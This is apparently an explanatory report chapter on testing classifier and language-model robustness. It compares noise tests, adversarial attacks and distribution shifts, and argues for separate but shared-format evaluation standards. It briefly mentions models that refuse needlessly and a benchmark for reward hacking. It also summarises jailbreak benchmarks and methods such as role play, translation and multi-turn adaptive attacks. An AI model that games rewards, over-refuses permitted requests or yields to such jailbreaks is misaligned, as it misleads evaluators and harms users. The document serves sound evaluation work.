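This is the radius formula from randomised smoothing, with μ = 1 − *p*. For noise of strength 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 0.23. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a common research dataset, have 3,072 colour values, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54, from the original. An attacker can fool the classifier with a change about 1/24 the size of noise that fools it once in 100 tries. With so many dimensions, almost all of a random change is in directions that bring the picture no closer to an error.

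Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors in several image classifiers were roughly where the formula predicts. In one example, a classifier mistook a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies of the image. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. However, an attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

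A theorem that holds for every classifier also links the two kinds of failure. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error rate μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The theorem covers only pictures that are already noisy, so the evidence for a link in unaltered pictures comes from the experiments.

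Models trained against attacks also did better in noise, and training with noise made models moderately harder to attack. Several published defences that Athalye and colleagues had defeated also failed to improve performance in noise, so a noise test is an easy way to expose a defence that only appears to work.

Failing a noise test is much more informative than passing one. A classifier that fails on 1% of noisy copies probably has errors close enough to the original picture for an attacker to find easily. To rule out errors within a distance of 0.5 using the same noise, the tester would have to show an error rate below about 0.3 in a million. By the rule of three, that takes about 10 million noisy copies of each picture without a failure, and the conclusion would still hold only if the classifier's decision boundary were flat.

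Even if both kinds of failure come from the same error set, the tests measure different properties of it. A noise test measures how much of the region around an image the errors fill, while an attack test measures how close the nearest error is. Two classifiers can have errors filling the same share of that region but at different minimum distances from the image, so a shared source of failure doesn't by itself make passing one test evidence for passing the other.

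Ford and colleagues also found exceptions. Training against attacks lowered accuracy on pictures with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%, and also worsened results in fog. Another classifier, trained with noise, correctly classified 57% of very noisy photographs, but only 10% when the same kind of photographs had been compressed, a change people can hardly see.

### Little transfer to new photographs

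Noise is an artificial change, but a hospital or car maker needs to know about natural changes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. Nicholas Carlini worked on both this study and the noise study, but this one covers far more models and includes unaltered photographs.

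Such a comparison needs a way to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% on standard photographs to 75% on new ones, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is better on both sets, but it loses more. Taori and colleagues compare each model with what ordinary models of the same standard accuracy achieve. They fit a curve β through the results of 78 models trained without any special robustness method, and define effective robustness as

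ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard set and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one. If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy get 68% of the new photographs right, and those with 90% get 79% right (invented figures), the first model has an effective robustness of 7 points and the second of −3.

On the repeated ImageNet test set by Recht and colleagues, effective robustness hardly depended on how well a model handled artificial changes. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for attacks, where 1 would mean a perfect relationship and 0 none. One reason is that effective robustness varied little between models. Even the exceptions, which were trained on far more data, gained only about one or two points. Still, a buyer who chose the model with the best score against attacks would have gained nothing on the new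 photographs.

The results were different for video. Taori and colleagues took a frame, tested the model on its neighbours, and counted the model as wrong if it failed on any of them. This search among natural pictures lies between a shift test and an attack. Models trained against attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But their worst-case accuracy was on average 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than that of the same type of model without that training. Their accuracy fell less between the ordinary and worst-case tests mainly because it was lower to begin with.

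Adversarial training helped more with pictures of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate on those pictures than its normally trained counterpart. Whether robustness to attacks carries over to a distribution shift therefore depends on the shift, and a developer who wants to rely on this should have to demonstrate it for that shift.

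### When improving one result worsens the other

Training against attacks can also make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that this accuracy fell as they trained against stronger attacks. They suggest the loss may be unavoidable because robustness and accuracy are different goals. According to a summary in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019), they trace the conflict mainly to the features a model has to use.

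A test on ordinary inputs can favour the classifier that is easier to attack. Suppose the digits on a road sign identify the speed limit 95% of the time, while thousands of faint colour differences together identify it 99% of the time. An attacker who may change every colour value slightly can reverse all the faint differences but can't redraw the digits. A classifier that uses the colours is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs and almost never under attack, while one that uses only the digits is right 95% of the time in both cases.

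Ford and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict their results. The same training can lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, which Tsipras and colleagues measured, and raise accuracy on corrupted ones, which Ford and colleagues measured.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

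error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary. Suppose a recogniser misreads 5% of unaltered signs, and an attacker can make it misread another 35% by adding stickers. Its error under attack is then 40%. Testing a million unaltered signs would measure the 5% more precisely but would not measure the 35%.

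Ordinary error can't exceed error under attack on the same population, because an attacker may also leave a sign alone. A proof that a system misclassifies at most 10% of signs under any permitted sticker would therefore show that it misclassifies at most 10% without one. But that bound is too loose for a car maker that has to show an ordinary error below 1%, and it provides no evidence about fog unless the test included signs in fog.

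Zhang and colleagues used this split to design a training method that trades accuracy against robustness. If a standard tested only one of the two, developers would have a reason to improve that one by giving up some of the other.

For language models, the corresponding risk is that a developer prevents harmful answers by making the model refuse too much. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 hostile prompts about subjects such as weapons and terrorism, pairs each prompt with a harmless one. It scores harmful answers and needless refusals separately, so a good result on one can't offset a bad result on the other.

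### Language models under both tests

The image studies are several years old, and language models fail in different ways. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) sent 1,200 ordinary hazardous requests in 12 categories, such as violent crime and privacy, to 39 openly available text models. They then rewrote each request with known jailbreak methods, including role play and translation, and sent the new versions to the same models for comparison. A language model judged all the answers.

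On average, 79.89% of answers were safe before the rewriting and 60.07% afterwards, and every model did worse under attack. The benchmark also grades each result by comparing the model's share of unsafe answers with that of a reference model. The grades in the right-hand column are based on an invented figure of 10% unsafe answers for the reference model.

| Grade | Unsafe answers | With a reference of 10% |
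|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | At most 5% |
| Good | More than half but less than 1.5 times the reference | Between 5% and 15% |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference | From 15% to just under 30% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | At least 30% |

Goel and colleagues use the same grade bands for both tests. Under attack, 29 models dropped by one grade, six dropped by two, and four kept their grade. Five of the six fell from Good to Poor, so a Good grade on ordinary requests did not guarantee even a Fair grade under attack. The grades are also relative to a reference model, so a model's grade can change if the organisers choose a different reference.

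The judge's errors make the size of the average drop doubtful. On checked examples rewritten with the attack methods, the judge missed 17.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. Correcting for these errors with the earlier formula for attack success rates lowers the share of unsafe answers under attack from about 40% to 19%, which is no higher than the uncorrected 20% for ordinary requests.

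The judge must have had a lower false-alarm rate on the ordinary requests, because wrongly flagging 29.7% of safe answers would alone have produced more than the 20% it reported. It may therefore have been stricter with answers to attacks, which would account for some of the drop. Nearly every attack method lowered at least one model's score by more than 30 points, which is harder to explain by false alarms alone. Goel and colleagues say that using the same judge makes the results strictly comparable, but that is true only if the judge makes similar errors in both tests.

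The attack score also understates what a determined attacker could do. It weights every method equally, but a few were much more effective than the rest, and an attacker can choose the best one. The methods were also publicly known and not tailored to a particular model. MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, aimed to release a final version with a more accurate judge in early 2026 (*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*). A June 2026 copy of its website still listed the draft.

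Even two attack tests can rank the same models differently. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco researchers tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, about 8%. If the ranking from one attack test can be wrong for another, a test without any attacker is unlikely to be a safe substitute for either.

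### The case for two standards

Separate standards would let each kind of test use its own methods and experts. A test for ordinary error needs a representative sample and people who know the right answers, such as radiologists, while an attack test needs a search for weaknesses and people who are good at breaking systems. A committee with both groups may spend much of its time on matters that half its members know little about.

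The tests also need different disclosure rules. An organiser may keep ordinary test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but publishing them afterwards does little harm. A successful attack can harm users as soon as it becomes public. Goel and colleagues therefore report their attacks privately to the owners of the models. They cite the practice in conventional security of giving a supplier time, typically 30, 60 or 90 days, to repair a weakness before anyone publishes it.

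Attack results usually go out of date sooner than results from random samples, and so do results from test sets built by searching for failures. Taori and colleagues describe Swag, a language test filtered to be hard for existing models. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model scored 86%. Attack software also needs upkeep, but Owotogbe and colleagues found that only five of 28 open-source tools for testing robustness had received changes in the 180 days before January 2026. A random sample of road signs can remain useful for much longer if the signs and the traffic stay much the same.

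Severity ratings also differ between the two kinds of failure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a common rating for jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the rating gives zero to three points each for what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The last two criteria don't apply to accidental conditions such as fog, so a rating for accidents would need to replace them with how often the conditions occur.

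The main weakness of separate standards is that some failures combine an attack with unusual conditions. The earlier claims for the road-sign recogniser covered fog without stickers and stickers without fog. With invented results, the recogniser could pass every test and still be easy to attack on a foggy day:

| Conditions | Permitted failures | Measured failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight, no stickers | 1% | 0.5% |
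| Fog, no stickers | 3% | 2% |
| Clear daylight, best sticker found | 10% | 8% |
| Fog, best sticker found | No limit set | 40% |

Two committees could each regard the last row as the other's job, as could happen with the car industry's separate standards. The same problem arises with language models when an attacker translates a request into a language that is rare in the training data, which is both an attack and a distribution shift. A team that tests attacks only in English and a team that tests other languages only with harmless requests would both miss it.

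### One format, separate tests

An intermediate solution is to use the same form of claim and reporting rules for both kinds of test, but keep their methods and acceptance criteria separate. Every report would have the same nine parts, name the same version of the system and define failure in the same way. The road authority's sample and the sticker search would remain separate tests, each with its own limit, testers and expiry date.

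AILuminate shows that much of this is practical, since it runs both tests on the same models and requests. A standard should also require testers to measure the judge's errors separately for each test and to publish failure rates as well as grades. Otherwise, a grade of "Good" could suggest more than the test supports. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning argues in a paper (announced in BIML, 2026) that people should use benchmarks to compare models on specific tasks and never treat the scores as security ratings.

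Combining the results into one number would be a mistake, even when the tests share a format. If a system fails on 1% of ordinary inputs and 39% of attacked ones, the average of 20% describes neither situation. AILuminate's main metric, the "Resilience Gap", is the ordinary safe rate minus the safe rate under attack. Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations set a maximum gap before release. But in their results, the category with the smallest gap, sexual content, also had the lowest safe rate in both tests, at 59.28% and 52.87%. The gap can show developers what attacks change, but a standard should limit each failure rate directly.

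Public reporting is starting to show separate tests side by side. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI security, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One tests whether models follow malicious instructions planted in outside content, and another tests for reward hacking, which needs no attacker. If both benchmarks cover the same current models, anyone can check whether models that resist planted instructions also do less reward hacking. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself and has a policy against conflicts of interest.

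A developer could fill in every field of a shared format and still choose an easy test, just as they could under a process standard. The format would therefore need the same minimum requirements for samples and expert hours. It would also add paperwork for small companies with low-risk products, though they could reuse the system description in every report.

A shared format can cover combined failures by requiring an entry for attacks under unusual conditions, even if the entry is "not tested". Testing every combination would be impractical. Ten kinds of weather and 14 types of sticker make 140 combinations, and showing a failure rate below 1% in each would take 41,860 signs without a miss. The attack team can instead treat the weather as one of the attacker's choices, start with the conditions in which the recogniser did worst without stickers, and try the others as time allows. Stickers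 may change which weather is worst, so the report should list the combinations the team tried.
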